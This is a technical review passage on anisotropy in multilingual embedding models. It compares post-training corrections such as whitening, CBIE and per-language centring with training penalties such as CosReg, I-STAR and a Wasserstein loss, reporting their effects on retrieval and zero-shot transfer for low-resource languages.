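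OmniSONAR's results are also some evidence that spreading sentences apart is not enough for good zero-shot performance. Its training includes a contrastive loss that pushes unrelated sentences apart, at least in the languages it covers. The version for 200 languages had an error rate of 0.7% on those languages but 59.4% on the 1,560 Bible languages, most of which were new to it. The error rate on the Bible languages fell to 3.9% after training on the larger set. Janeiro and colleagues did not measure how crowded sentences in the new languages were before this training, so crowding may still have contributed to the errors.

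### Familiar tokens with the wrong meanings

Transfer can also fail when every token is familiar. Hsu, Liu and Lee (2019), in *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning...*, made artificial languages by permuting the vocabularies of English and Chinese, replacing words with others from the same language. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on ordinary reading comprehension questions, whose answers are passages from the text, and tested it on the permuted versions. They used an F1 score to measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

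| Fine-tuning language | Test language | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 88.6 |
| English | Chinese | 78.8 |
| English | Permuted English | 11.5 |
| English | Permuted Chinese | 17.5 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 88.7 |
| Chinese | Permuted Chinese | 25.7 |

Hsu and colleagues wanted to know whether the model finds answers just by matching words in the question with words in the text. A consistent permutation preserves these matches, so the low scores mean that the model needs more than word matches to find answers.

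The test also separates how well the model has learned a language from the quality of that language's token embeddings. All the tokens in permuted English come from English, which multilingual BERT handles well, so unknown tokens, single bytes and untrained embeddings cannot explain the failure. The model has learned the tokens but not their new meanings. That could be enough to make transfer fail, even without crowding among the input embeddings.

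Hsu and colleagues did not measure the average cosine of the hidden states, so the states in later layers may still be crowded. But if they are crowded because the model could not interpret the sentences, spreading them out would not supply the missing meanings.

A permuted language is also harder than most real unseen languages. It has no related languages, and its tokens are misleading, since the token for "river" might now mean "because". An unseen language such as Papiamento shares many words with Spanish and Portuguese, so its tokens often keep some of their usual meaning.

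## Does correcting the geometry after training help?

Correcting a finished model's embeddings can make sentence retrieval much more accurate, especially if the model was never trained to compare sentences. But corrected models still do worse than a model trained on translated sentence pairs. Part of the gain comes from bringing languages closer together rather than from spreading out the sentences within each language.

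### Four corrections

All four methods below transform the model's embeddings without changing its weights. Each transformation is based on a sample of text, often the task's own sentences.

*Centring per language* subtracts from each embedding $x$ the mean $\mu_\ell$ of the $N_\ell$ embeddings in its language $\ell$:

$$\tilde x = x - \mu_\ell, \qquad \mu_\ell = \frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_i x_i^{(\ell)}$$

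*Removal of top components*, which Mu and Viswanath introduced in *All-but-the-Top*, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of all embeddings and then everything that lies along the $k$ strongest principal components $u_1, \dots, u_k$:

$$\tilde x = (x-\mu) - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((x-\mu)\cdot u_j\big)\,u_j$$

*Whitening* keeps all the components but rescales each to a variance of 1. If the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has its eigenvectors in the columns of $D$ and the variances along them in the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, then

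$$\Sigma = D\Lambda D^\top, \qquad \tilde x = D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top(x-\mu)$$

For a cloud of points with variances of 75 and 1, whitening divides the first coordinate by 8.7 and leaves the second unchanged, so IsoScore rises from 0.03 to 1. Whitening also gives directions with very little variance as much weight as the others, though they may contain mostly noise.

*Cluster-based isotropy enhancement* (CBIE) comes from Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*. They argued that token vectors form clusters with different dominant directions, which a single global correction would miss. CBIE works as follows:

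1. It groups the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre.
2. It subtracts each cluster's mean from the vectors in that cluster.
3. It computes the principal components of each cluster separately.
4. It removes the strongest of them, 12 per cluster in the multilingual studies below.

### How the nearest neighbour can change

Suppose English sentence embeddings have a mean of (4, 0), and a search compares a query with two of them, (4, 3) and (6, 0). The query is (4, 1), from a language that also has a mean of (4, 0), and its correct translation is (4, 3). The query has a cosine of 0.92 with the translation and 0.97 with the other sentence, so the search returns the wrong one. Subtracting the mean turns the query into (0, 1), the translation into (0, 3) and the wrong sentence into (2, 0). The cosines are now 1 and 0, so the search returns the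 translation.

If the two languages have different means, the shared vector is only part of the problem. Suppose the query's language has a mean of (6, 0) instead, so the same query becomes (6, 1). If both languages contribute the same number of sentences, the mean of all sentences is (5, 0).

| Correction | Cosine with the translation | Cosine with the wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.99 |
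| Subtract the mean of all sentences | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Subtract each language's own mean | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the common mean lowers both cosines, but the wrong sentence still has the higher one because the offset between the languages (the difference between their means) happens to point in the same direction as that sentence's content. Only subtracting each language's own mean removes this offset.

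### Retrieval with XLM-R and multilingual BERT

Hämmerl and colleagues applied CBIE and whitening to sentence embeddings from layer 8 and repeated the Tatoeba retrieval test. Multilingual S-BERT, which is XLM-R trained further on parallel text, provides a comparison. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which the search found the right translation.

| Model | Average cosine between sentences, uncorrected | Uncorrected | CBIE | Whitening |
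|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.4 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| mBERT | 0.73 | 37.5 | 45.8 | 45.1 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 0.35 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 87.4 |

Whitening, a simple operation, closed more than half of the gap between XLM-R and S-BERT without any parallel text. XLM-R's embeddings therefore contain far more usable information than raw cosine similarity captures.

The average cosine explains little of the remaining difference. Both corrections brought it to almost 0 in all three models, yet accuracy with whitening still ranged from 45% to 87%. Lowering the average cosine also doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. XLM-R's largest outlier dimension accounts for most of its average cosine, but when Hämmerl and colleagues set that dimension to zero, accuracy rose by only 2.6 points. Setting 18 large dimensions to zero raised accuracy by 9.7 points, half as much as whitening did.

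They also compared the cosines of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. For Arabic–English pairs, whitening raised XLM-R's correlation with the ratings from 0.11 to 0.36 but lowered S-BERT's from 0.77 to 0.75. Either correction slightly lowered S-BERT's correlations on all four sets of pairs. Hämmerl and colleagues report that *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) had already found this pattern in English. S-BERT's correlations probably fell because its training gives more variance to differences that matter for meaning, and the corrections undo some of this weighting.

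### Finding translations in Occitan, Upper Sorbian and Chuvash

In Tatoeba, every sentence has a translation among the candidates. *Improving Parallel Sentence Mining for Low-Resource and Endangered Languages* (Okabe, Hämmerl and Fraser, 2025) tested a harder and more realistic task, in which only about 6% of sentences have a translation. The Occitan–Spanish test set has about 23,000 sentences in each language but only 1,457 true pairs. The other test sets pair Upper Sorbian with German and Chuvash with Russian.

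Their search scores a pair of sentences by

$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

where $r$ is a sentence's average cosine with its 20 nearest neighbours. It pairs each sentence with the highest-scoring candidate and discards pairs below a threshold, which Okabe and colleagues tuned on separate training data. Adding the same amount to every cosine would not change this score, because the additions cancel. An improvement from CBIE must therefore come from changes in the relative similarity of sentences.

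The next table gives F-scores, which combine precision (the share of returned pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of true pairs that are found). LaBSE is a sentence encoder trained on parallel text. Glot500 extends XLM-R with a larger vocabulary and further training on monolingual text only.

| Model | Source languages in its training data | Occitan–Spanish | Upper Sorbian–German | Chuvash–Russian |
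|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | None | 48.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| LaBSE | None | 93.5 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Glot500 | All three | 72.6 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| Glot500 with CBIE | All three | 83.3 | 43.2 | 41.5 |

CBIE improved Glot500 on every pair, mainly by raising precision. For Upper Sorbian, precision rose from 23% to 61% and recall from 19% to 33%. For example, one Occitan sentence says that someone now teaches at Nagoya University. Glot500 had matched it with a Spanish sentence about a man named Pablo living in Parácuaro, with a score of −0.004. After CBIE, the best match was the correct sentence, with a score of 0.118.

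These gains do not show that CBIE works for unseen languages, because Glot500's pretraining data contained over a million sentences in Occitan, about 800,000 in Chuvash and 100,000 in Upper Sorbian. The three languages were new to XLM-R and LaBSE, but Okabe and colleagues did not report CBIE results for either model. They left it out for LaBSE because sentence encoders benefit little from it.

The uncorrected scores show how much related languages and parallel data matter. XLM-R did far better on Occitan, which is close to Spanish and French, than on Upper Sorbian or Chuvash. Upper Sorbian also has well-covered relatives, Czech and Polish, but XLM-R found almost none of its German translations. LaBSE reached 67.2 on the same pair, probably because its parallel training data had aligned other Slavic languages with German. Glot500 beat LaBSE only on Chuvash, a Turkic language that differs greatly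 from its relatives. In that case, some text in the language itself helped more than parallel data in other languages.

Exposure to the language also helped more than correcting the geometry in Chuvash. Glot500's additional pretraining and vocabulary put it 34.8 points ahead of XLM-R, and CBIE added only 3.7. In Upper Sorbian, the gains were 19.4 points from Glot500 and 22.3 from CBIE. Okabe and colleagues suggest that CBIE helps more when the two languages in a pair are related, but Upper Sorbian also had the least pretraining data of the three, and three language pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

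### The shared direction and the offset between languages

Neither study shows how much of the improvement comes from removing a direction common to all sentences and how much from removing the offset between languages. CBIE subtracts each language's own means when researchers fit it to the languages separately, and it may do the same when they fit it to both together, because k-means can sort the sentences by language.

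Some evidence suggests that the offset matters. Hämmerl and colleagues plotted XLM-R's embeddings with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together, and found that Arabic and Bengali were each almost completely separated from English. A vector shared by all sentences cannot cause this separation, because adding it doesn't change the distances between embeddings. CBIE raised retrieval accuracy by more than 20 points in Arabic and Bengali, but by only about 5 in German.

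Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, separated the two effects in the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study used the 600-million-parameter version and the words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "night", in 135 languages. It split the embedding of concept $c$ in language $\ell$ into four parts:

$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar e + \mu_c + o_\ell + \epsilon_{c,\ell}$$

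Here $\bar e$ is the mean of all embeddings, $\mu_c$ is the concept's component, $o_\ell$ is the language's offset from the overall mean, and $\epsilon_{c,\ell}$ is the remainder. For words without context, concepts accounted for 44.7% of the variance, language offsets for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%.

Mathewson then divided the average cosine distance between concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. A higher ratio means words group more by meaning than by language. The ratio was 1.15 for raw embeddings, only slightly above the 1.01 for random labels. Subtracting the common mean raised it to 1.76, and subtracting each language's own mean raised it to 2.46. Removing the common direction and removing the offsets thus contributed about equally.

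Centring per language could not remove the 29.6% of variance in the remainder, which differs from word to word within a language. The size of the offsets also depends on the input. When Mathewson put each word into the same English sentence, offsets made up only 3.8% of the variance, and centring per language raised the ratio from 2.25 to just 2.69. The experiment measured how words group in one model, so it does not show whether centring improves translation or any other task.

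Search in a collection that mixes languages is a more practical test, because an offset there favours documents in the language of the query. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, correct only this offset. They average the difference between documents and their English translations,

$$V_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(z_i^{(\ell)} - z_i^{(\text{en})}\big)$$

and subtract $\alpha V_\ell$ from every document in language $\ell$, with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This leaves the direction shared by all languages in place. The table compares SHIFT with centring per language for English queries. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of a measure from 0 to 1 (nDCG@20) that rewards a search for ranking relevant documents near the top.

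| Search model | Uncorrected | SHIFT | Centring per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.737 | 0.721 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 0.758 | 0.765 | 0.762 |
| bge-m3 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.703 |

For embeddinggemma and bge-m3, the best strength was 1, which removes the whole offset and helped slightly. At that strength, centring differs from SHIFT only in also subtracting the English mean from every query and document. This extra step removes the shared direction, and it lowered both scores slightly. The comparison is less exact for multilingual-e5-large, where the best strength was 0.6. Jang and colleagues also chose the strengths using the same benchmarks on which they report results, which may favour SHIFT a little.

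The large gain for multilingual-e5-large is notable because offsets seem to be a small part of the means in this family of models. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested a version trained to follow instructions and found a cosine of 0.97 between its mean for English and its mean for ten languages combined. The means had lengths of about 0.85 and 0.84, and the difference between them had length 0.2. Most of the mean is therefore shared across languages, but the small part that differs can still determine the ranking when documents in many languages are ranked together.

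Centring per language also works well in newer models that generate text. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used image descriptions in English and ten other languages, computing each language's mean on about half of the descriptions and testing retrieval on the rest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, centring reduced the average cosine between unrelated descriptions in English and another language from 0.79 to 0.001. It raised retrieval accuracy from 96.4% to 99.97%, with the largest gains in Hindi and Thai, which started at 89% and 88%.

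The offset also affects the model's output. Zheng and colleagues shifted the hidden states for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese text towards the English mean while InternVL3.5-14B was generating responses. A shift of about 0.3% of the states' length switched every response to English. Reversing the shift in later layers mostly restored the original language, but the responses then mentioned only 8% of the objects in the images, compared with 52% before. Centring is therefore suitable for embeddings extracted for search, but it can damage the responses if applied to hidden states during generation.

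### Why a correction adds no information

Whitening is invertible as long as every direction has some variance, so anything computable from the whitened embeddings is also computable from the originals. A linear classifier makes this easy to see. If $\tilde x = W(x-\mu)$ with the symmetric whitening matrix $W$, then

$$w\cdot x + b = (W^{-1}w)\cdot\tilde x + (b + w\cdot\mu)$$

Every linear classifier on the original embeddings thus has an exact counterpart on the whitened ones, and vice versa. The same holds for centring with a known mean. Cosine similarity benefits from these corrections because it has no trainable weights that could cancel a shared direction or reduce the influence of a dominant one.

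Results on English tasks fit this explanation, although they come from CBIE, which is not invertible. When Rajaee and Pilehvar predicted human similarity ratings using only the cosines between BERT's vectors, CBIE raised the correlation on one benchmark from 0.47 to 0.66. When they trained a small neural network on the vectors for six classification tasks, CBIE raised the average score only from 61.2 to 63.2. Training was also faster with the corrected vectors, so geometry can affect how easily a classifier learns even when the correction adds no information. Fine-tuning for zero-shot transfer should likewise benefit less from correction than retrieval does.

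CBIE and the removal of top components both discard information, so they help only if the task doesn't need that information. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the directions CBIE removes partly encode sentence structure and verb tense. Before correction, BERT's vectors for a verb were closer together when they shared a tense but not a meaning (an average distance of 14.2) than when they shared a meaning but not a tense (14.9). Correction reversed the order, with distances of 10.5 for shared tense and 10.3 for shared meaning. This helps with comparing meanings but hurts any task that depends on tense.

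Correcting the geometry after training can be severely limited for an unseen language. No correction can separate two sentences that the tokenizer has reduced to the same unknown tokens. If two embeddings differ only in ways unrelated to meaning, whitening enlarges those differences.

### Dependence on a sample of text

A correction fitted to one language may not work in another. In their later study of multilingual BERT, Rajaee and Pilehvar fitted CBIE either to the test sentences or to English sentences only. The table gives rank correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

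| Sentence pairs | Uncorrected | Fitted to the test sentences | Fitted to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–Arabic | 51.8 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| Spanish–Spanish | 64.2 | 70.9 | 65.7 |
| Arabic–English | 10.6 | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| Spanish–English | 31.3 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| Turkish–English | 17.8 | 25.6 | 19.9 |

Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that the dominant directions encode similar information across languages. The results for pairs within one language give this little support, since the correction fitted to English achieved only 1.0 of the 12.5 points gained in Arabic and 1.5 of the 6.7 gained in Spanish. It did better on most pairs that include English, but half the sentences in those pairs are English.

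Fitting a correction to the test sentences, as Hämmerl and colleagues and Okabe and colleagues also did, requires no translations or ratings, but all the sentences must be available in advance. A search engine that receives one query at a time needs a stored correction, and to centre per language, it must also identify the query's language. The text used to compute that correction should also resemble the new text. A mean computed from Bible verses, often the only text available in a small language, includes features of religious writing that a news article doesn't share.

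Centring needs much less text than whitening. A language's mean estimated from 100 independent sentences has a sampling variance only 1% as large as the variance of single sentences, so centring is feasible for almost any written language. Whitening in 768 dimensions requires estimating 295,296 variances and covariances. If the sample has 769 sentences or fewer, exact whitening generally makes them all equally distant from one another, so every pair has the same cosine and a search within the sample cannot rank them.

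## Does training against anisotropy improve performance in other languages?

Adding a penalty during training can make a model's vectors much less crowded, but it has improved performance in other languages only slightly and inconsistently. In the most direct test, on ten African languages, the average gain was close to zero. In an earlier experiment on zero-shot transfer, performance improved by 1.5 points, but only on one task.

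### Three training penalties

Each of these penalties is an extra term in the training loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets its strength.

*CosReg* penalises the average cosine directly. Gao, He and colleagues proposed it for token embeddings, and later papers also apply it to hidden states. For $M$ vectors $h_i$ in a training batch, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

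The closed form for the average cosine implies that the double sum divided by $M^2$ equals $\|\bar u\|^2 - 1/M$, where $\bar u$ is the mean of the vectors after scaling each to length 1. CosReg therefore pushes the vectors away from their shared direction, and its penalty reaches its minimum when $\bar u$ is zero.

*I-STAR* penalises uneven variance instead. Rudman and Eickhoff introduced it in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, with the loss

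$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

IsoScore★ is a version of IsoScore that works on small batches. The method computes it as follows:

1. It computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_X$ of the token vectors in the batch.
2. It mixes this with a reference matrix $\Sigma_S$ from a much larger sample, such as 250,000 tokens, to get $(1-\zeta)\Sigma_X + \zeta\Sigma_S$.
3. It finds the variances along the principal components of the mixture and computes IsoScore from them.

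The mixing corrects for IsoScore's bias in small samples. Without it, a sample of 700 tokens from a 768-dimensional cloud with a true IsoScore of 0.86 would score only about 0.44. When Rudman and Eickhoff left out the reference matrix, BERT's accuracy on one inference task was about 6% lower than with the best mixture. The variance becomes more even when $\lambda$ is positive and less even when it is negative.

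The third penalty comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer on Multilingual Language Models*. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become another. Ji and colleagues scale the token vectors to length 1, treat them as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and compute their distance from a perfectly isotropic distribution centred on the origin:

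$$W = \|\mu\|^2 + 1 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma) - \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\,\text{Tr}(\Sigma^{1/2})$$

For vectors of length 1, $\|\mu\|^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is always 1, so the formula simplifies to

$$W = 2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the variances along the principal components. The sum is largest when the mean is zero and the variance is the same in every direction. The penalty therefore acts on both a shared direction and uneven variance.

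The table shows the size of each penalty, before weighting, for three sets of vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions.

| Vectors | CosReg | I-STAR | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of 0.96, remaining variation even | 0.96 | about 0 | 1.6 |
| Half point one way and half the opposite way | 0 | 1 | 1.94 |
| Spread evenly over all directions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can thus satisfy CosReg while nearly all its variance stays in one direction. Rudman and Eickhoff observed something close to this in three English encoders. CosReg moved the mean of the last layer towards zero, mostly by changing a single dimension, but IsoScore★ was still at most 0.007.

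### Contrastive training

Contrastive training also spreads vectors out, but at the same time it teaches the model which sentences belong together. The best-known version for sentence embeddings is *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021). It encodes every sentence in a batch twice with different dropout, which means that a random 10% of the values inside the network are set to zero each time. If $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are the two embeddings of sentence $i$, its loss is

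$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,h_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(h_i,h_j')/\tau)}$$

The numerator pulls the two embeddings of a sentence together, and the denominator pushes those of different sentences apart. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the loss focuses on the most similar pairs.

Gao, Yao and Chen show that, in large batches, the part of the contrastive loss that pushes sentences apart is at least the average cosine divided by the temperature $\tau$, so it can be low only if the average cosine is low. This part is also harder to satisfy than CosReg, because it gives similar pairs far more weight. At a temperature of 0.05, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has about 3,000 times the weight of a pair with a cosine of 0.5. Two tight groups on opposite sides of the origin would satisfy CosReg, but the contrastive loss would still push the sentences within each group apart.

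On seven English sentence-similarity benchmarks, the average rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, was 56.7 for BERT, 66.3 after whitening and 76.3 after this training. Spreading the embeddings out was not enough to produce this improvement. When Gao, Yao and Chen used the same dropout mask for both copies of a sentence, the embeddings still spread out, but those of sentences with similar meanings also moved apart. With this change, the correlation on one benchmark's development set was 43.6, compared with 82.5 for the normal method.

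*English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022) extends SimCSE to multilingual models and finds that contrastive training in English can produce sentence embeddings that work across languages. The result is encouraging for retrieval, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reducing crowding, because the training also changes which sentences are close to each other.

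### Continued pretraining in ten African languages

Meyer and Buys tested CosReg and I-STAR on the nine Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma models whose geometry they had compared across languages. They trained each model separately for one epoch on text in Kinyarwanda, Hausa, Amharic, isiXhosa, chiShona, isiZulu, Igbo, Yorùbá, Sesotho and Oromo. The text ranged from 6 million words in Oromo to 152 million in Hausa. For every model and language, they compared ordinary continued pretraining with the same training plus CosReg or I-STAR on the final layer, both with $\lambda = 1$.

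They then tested the models on IrokoBench's three tasks, with and without worked examples. The table shows how final-layer geometry changed from the base model, along with mean scores in percent. "CPT" is ordinary continued pretraining.

| Model | Average cosine, CPT | Average cosine, CosReg | IsoScore, I-STAR | Score, base | Score, CPT | Score, CosReg | Score, I-STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
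| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.096 | −0.278 | +0.014 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.023 | −0.176 | +0.022 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.020 | −0.202 | +0.027 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.105 | −0.620 | +0.004 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.095 | −0.491 | +0.006 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.004 | −0.691 | +0.001 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
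| Gemma 3 1B | −0.016 | −0.222 | +0.029 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.020 | −0.204 | +0.014 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.054 | −0.180 | +0.005 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

CosReg greatly reduced the average cosine between tokens in every model but hardly changed the scores. In Qwen3 8B, the average cosine fell by 0.69, yet the mean score was only 0.1 points higher than with ordinary continued pretraining. CosReg's average advantage over the nine models was 0.06 points. Its extra reduction in average cosine was also almost uncorrelated with its extra gain in score across models (correlation 0.07).

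The largest gain, 0.4 points in Gemma 3 4B, may be real but is not strong evidence that CosReg helps. When the gain is averaged the same way for each language, it is 1.4 points in Yorùbá, 0.7 in Oromo and at most 0.5 in the others. This variation implies a standard error of about 0.15 points for the overall gain. If CosReg had no effect, there would still be about a one in seven chance that at least one of the nine models would show a gain this large relative to its standard error.

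Meyer and Buys conclude that CosReg helps models with at least 4 billion parameters, but Qwen3 4B lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B gained less than Gemma 3 4B. The mathematics results support their conclusion best. Across the five models of this size, each tested with and without worked examples, CosReg raised the score in six of ten comparisons, made no difference in three and lowered it in one. The largest improvement was from 15.6% to 16.5% in Gemma 3 12B, and the average was 0.2 points.

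The four smaller models gained nothing on average, but most of their scores are too close to chance to be informative. After continued pretraining, they scored between 33% and 35% on inference, where guessing gives 33%, and between 24% and 30% on knowledge questions, where guessing gives 25%. A slight improvement in their representations might not change these scores.

I-STAR made the variance more even without improving the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, IsoScore rose by 0.027, or about 110 more effective dimensions as measured by the participation ratio, but the mean score was 0.2 points below that of ordinary continued pretraining. In Qwen3 8B, IsoScore rose by only 0.001, or about four dimensions, so the experiment barely tested the effect of more even variance in that model. Meyer and Buys infer from CosReg's better results that separating individual tokens matters more than using all dimensions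 evenly, but the differences are too small to support this.

The results of ordinary continued pretraining are further evidence against a strong effect of crowding. The two larger Gemma models gained 1.7 and 3.3 points even though their average cosines rose, and the two smaller Qwen3 models lost 0.3 and 0.2 points even though theirs fell. Across all nine models, the change in average cosine has a correlation of 0.79 with the change in score. This correlation doesn't show that crowding helps, because the models differ in many other ways, but it is hard to reconcile with Meyer and Buys's suggestion that continued pretraining may work partly by separating the vectors.

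### How far this test goes

This comparison is the closest available test of whether crowding causes poor performance in low-resource languages. The models with and without the penalty start from the same weights and are trained on the same text, so scarce data cannot explain a difference between them. The penalty also greatly reduced crowding in the final layer. If that crowding were a major obstacle, the scores should have risen by more than a fraction of a point.

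But the final layer may be where crowding does least harm. If every final hidden state is the sum of a shared part $m$ and an individual part $h'$, the score of token $i$ as a prediction is

$$w_i\cdot h = w_i\cdot m + w_i\cdot h'$$

The first term is the same in every context, so it only makes some tokens generally more likely than others. A large shared part may therefore do the model little harm, so removing it with the penalty may help little. CosReg left the geometry of the earlier layers almost unchanged. In pilot runs on three languages, Meyer and Buys also applied it to the last three, the last five or all layers and found no further improvement, but these runs covered only two models and one task.

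Every model was trained on text in the language before the test, so the experiment shows whether less crowding helps a model learn from that text. It can't show how crowding affects a language the model has never seen. It also didn't test sentence retrieval, which depends directly on cosines, or transfer from a task learned in English.

The results for unfamiliar scripts are even more limited. The paper describes its mean scores as averages over ten languages, but they match its detailed results only when Amharic is left out, so they cover only languages in Latin script. Calculated from the detailed results, CosReg's effect in Amharic ranged from −0.5 to +0.3 points, depending on the model.

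### Zero-shot transfer with the Wasserstein penalty

Ji and colleagues tested transfer from English in multilingual BERT and XLM-R Large. Their full method trains the model first with the Wasserstein penalty, then on English sentences with some words replaced by translations from bilingual dictionaries.

They also tested the penalty alone, but only with XLM-R on PAWS-X, a task in which the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table shows accuracy in percent.

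| Training | English | German | Spanish | French | Japanese | Korean | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 80.3 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| Wasserstein penalty only | 95.9 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Dictionary stage only | 95.4 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 88.2 |
| Both | 95.6 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.0 |

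The penalty alone raised the average from 87.0 to 88.5. This is probably more than noise, since the 95% confidence interval for ordinary training was ±0.8 over five runs. The gain averaged 1.6 points in the other languages but only 0.3 in English, as one would expect if isotropy mainly helped transfer, but English also had less room for improvement. The penalty cut errors by about 7% in English and by between 7% and 18% in the other languages.

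Part of the gain may have little to do with isotropy. Adding random noise to XLM-R's weights before training, a general method for reducing overfitting, raised the same average by 0.5 points. CosReg raised it by 0.7, but across the six combinations of model and task, it improved the average in three and lowered it in three.

CosReg also brought the average cosine between tokens close to zero, but the partition score still showed strong anisotropy. This agrees with the low IsoScore★ values that Rudman and Eickhoff found after CosReg. The Wasserstein penalty improved both the average cosine and the partition score.

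Ji and colleagues attribute the poor results of older methods to a loss of information about sentence structure. They trained a linear probe on English and tested it in six languages. The probe is a simple model that predicts a sentence's grammatical structure from its hidden states. The next table shows the percentage of words for which the probe found both the correct grammatical partner and the correct relation. BN and IsoBN are older methods that normalise the vectors during training.

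| XLM-R trained with | English | Russian | Turkish | Hindi | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 48.5 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 17.4 | 4.7 |
| BN | 19.2 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| IsoBN | 18.1 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Wasserstein penalty | 54.6 | 34.6 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 5.8 |

CosReg, whitening and cluster-based correction (CBIE) also caused sharp drops. For whitening, the drop may only mean that the information became harder to extract with the probe, because whitening is invertible if it keeps all the dimensions. The drops also don't explain the older methods' task results very well, since BN and IsoBN cut the probe's English score by more than half but slightly improved XLM-R's average on all three tasks.

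Almost all the languages in these tests have plenty of text. One exception is Swahili, in which the full method raised XLM-R's inference accuracy by 1.5 points, about the same as the average over all 15 languages. Ji and colleagues warn that their method may have little effect in languages absent from pretraining. It assumes that a model represents different languages in the same space, which may not be true for those languages. They also could not get the method to work on models that generate text, such as BLOOM.

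### Experiments in which isotropy did not help

Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, found no consistent benefit from three ways of increasing isotropy. The first was CosReg, applied to the output embeddings. The second was *spectrum control*, which pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly declining curve. The third was a *flow model*, an invertible network that maps the hidden states to a normal distribution.

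They tested these methods on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using English comprehension tasks. Of 100 comparisons with ordinary training, only two showed a significant improvement, about as many as would be expected by chance. They also trained mBART, a multilingual translation model, and measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation.

| Training | Partition score, English–Romanian | BLEU, English–Romanian | BLEU, German–English |
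|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 26.2 | 22.8 |
| CosReg | 0.88 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| Spectrum control, polynomial | 1.00 | 22.9 | 16.3 |
| Spectrum control, exponential | 1.00 | 22.9 | 16.2 |

These results are weaker evidence against isotropy than they seem. CosReg did not change the partition score, so its failure to improve translation reveals little about the effects of spreading vectors out. Spectrum control changed the score greatly, but it also disrupted training, and on two of the English tasks the models gave the same answer to every question. The perfect partition scores may also be partly due to shorter output vectors, since the score depends on vector length.

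Rudman and Eickhoff found that *less* isotropy could help. They trained BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine English tasks using I-STAR, which makes the variance more even when its weight is positive and less even when its weight is negative. The best weight was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task, so making the variance more even was clearly the worse choice in this setting. The evidence that reducing isotropy beats ordinary training is weaker. It raised scores in 21 of the 27 combinations, and the average gain across all 27 was 0.35 points. They could choose from 24 combinations of extra settings for I-STAR, which could account for part of this small gain.

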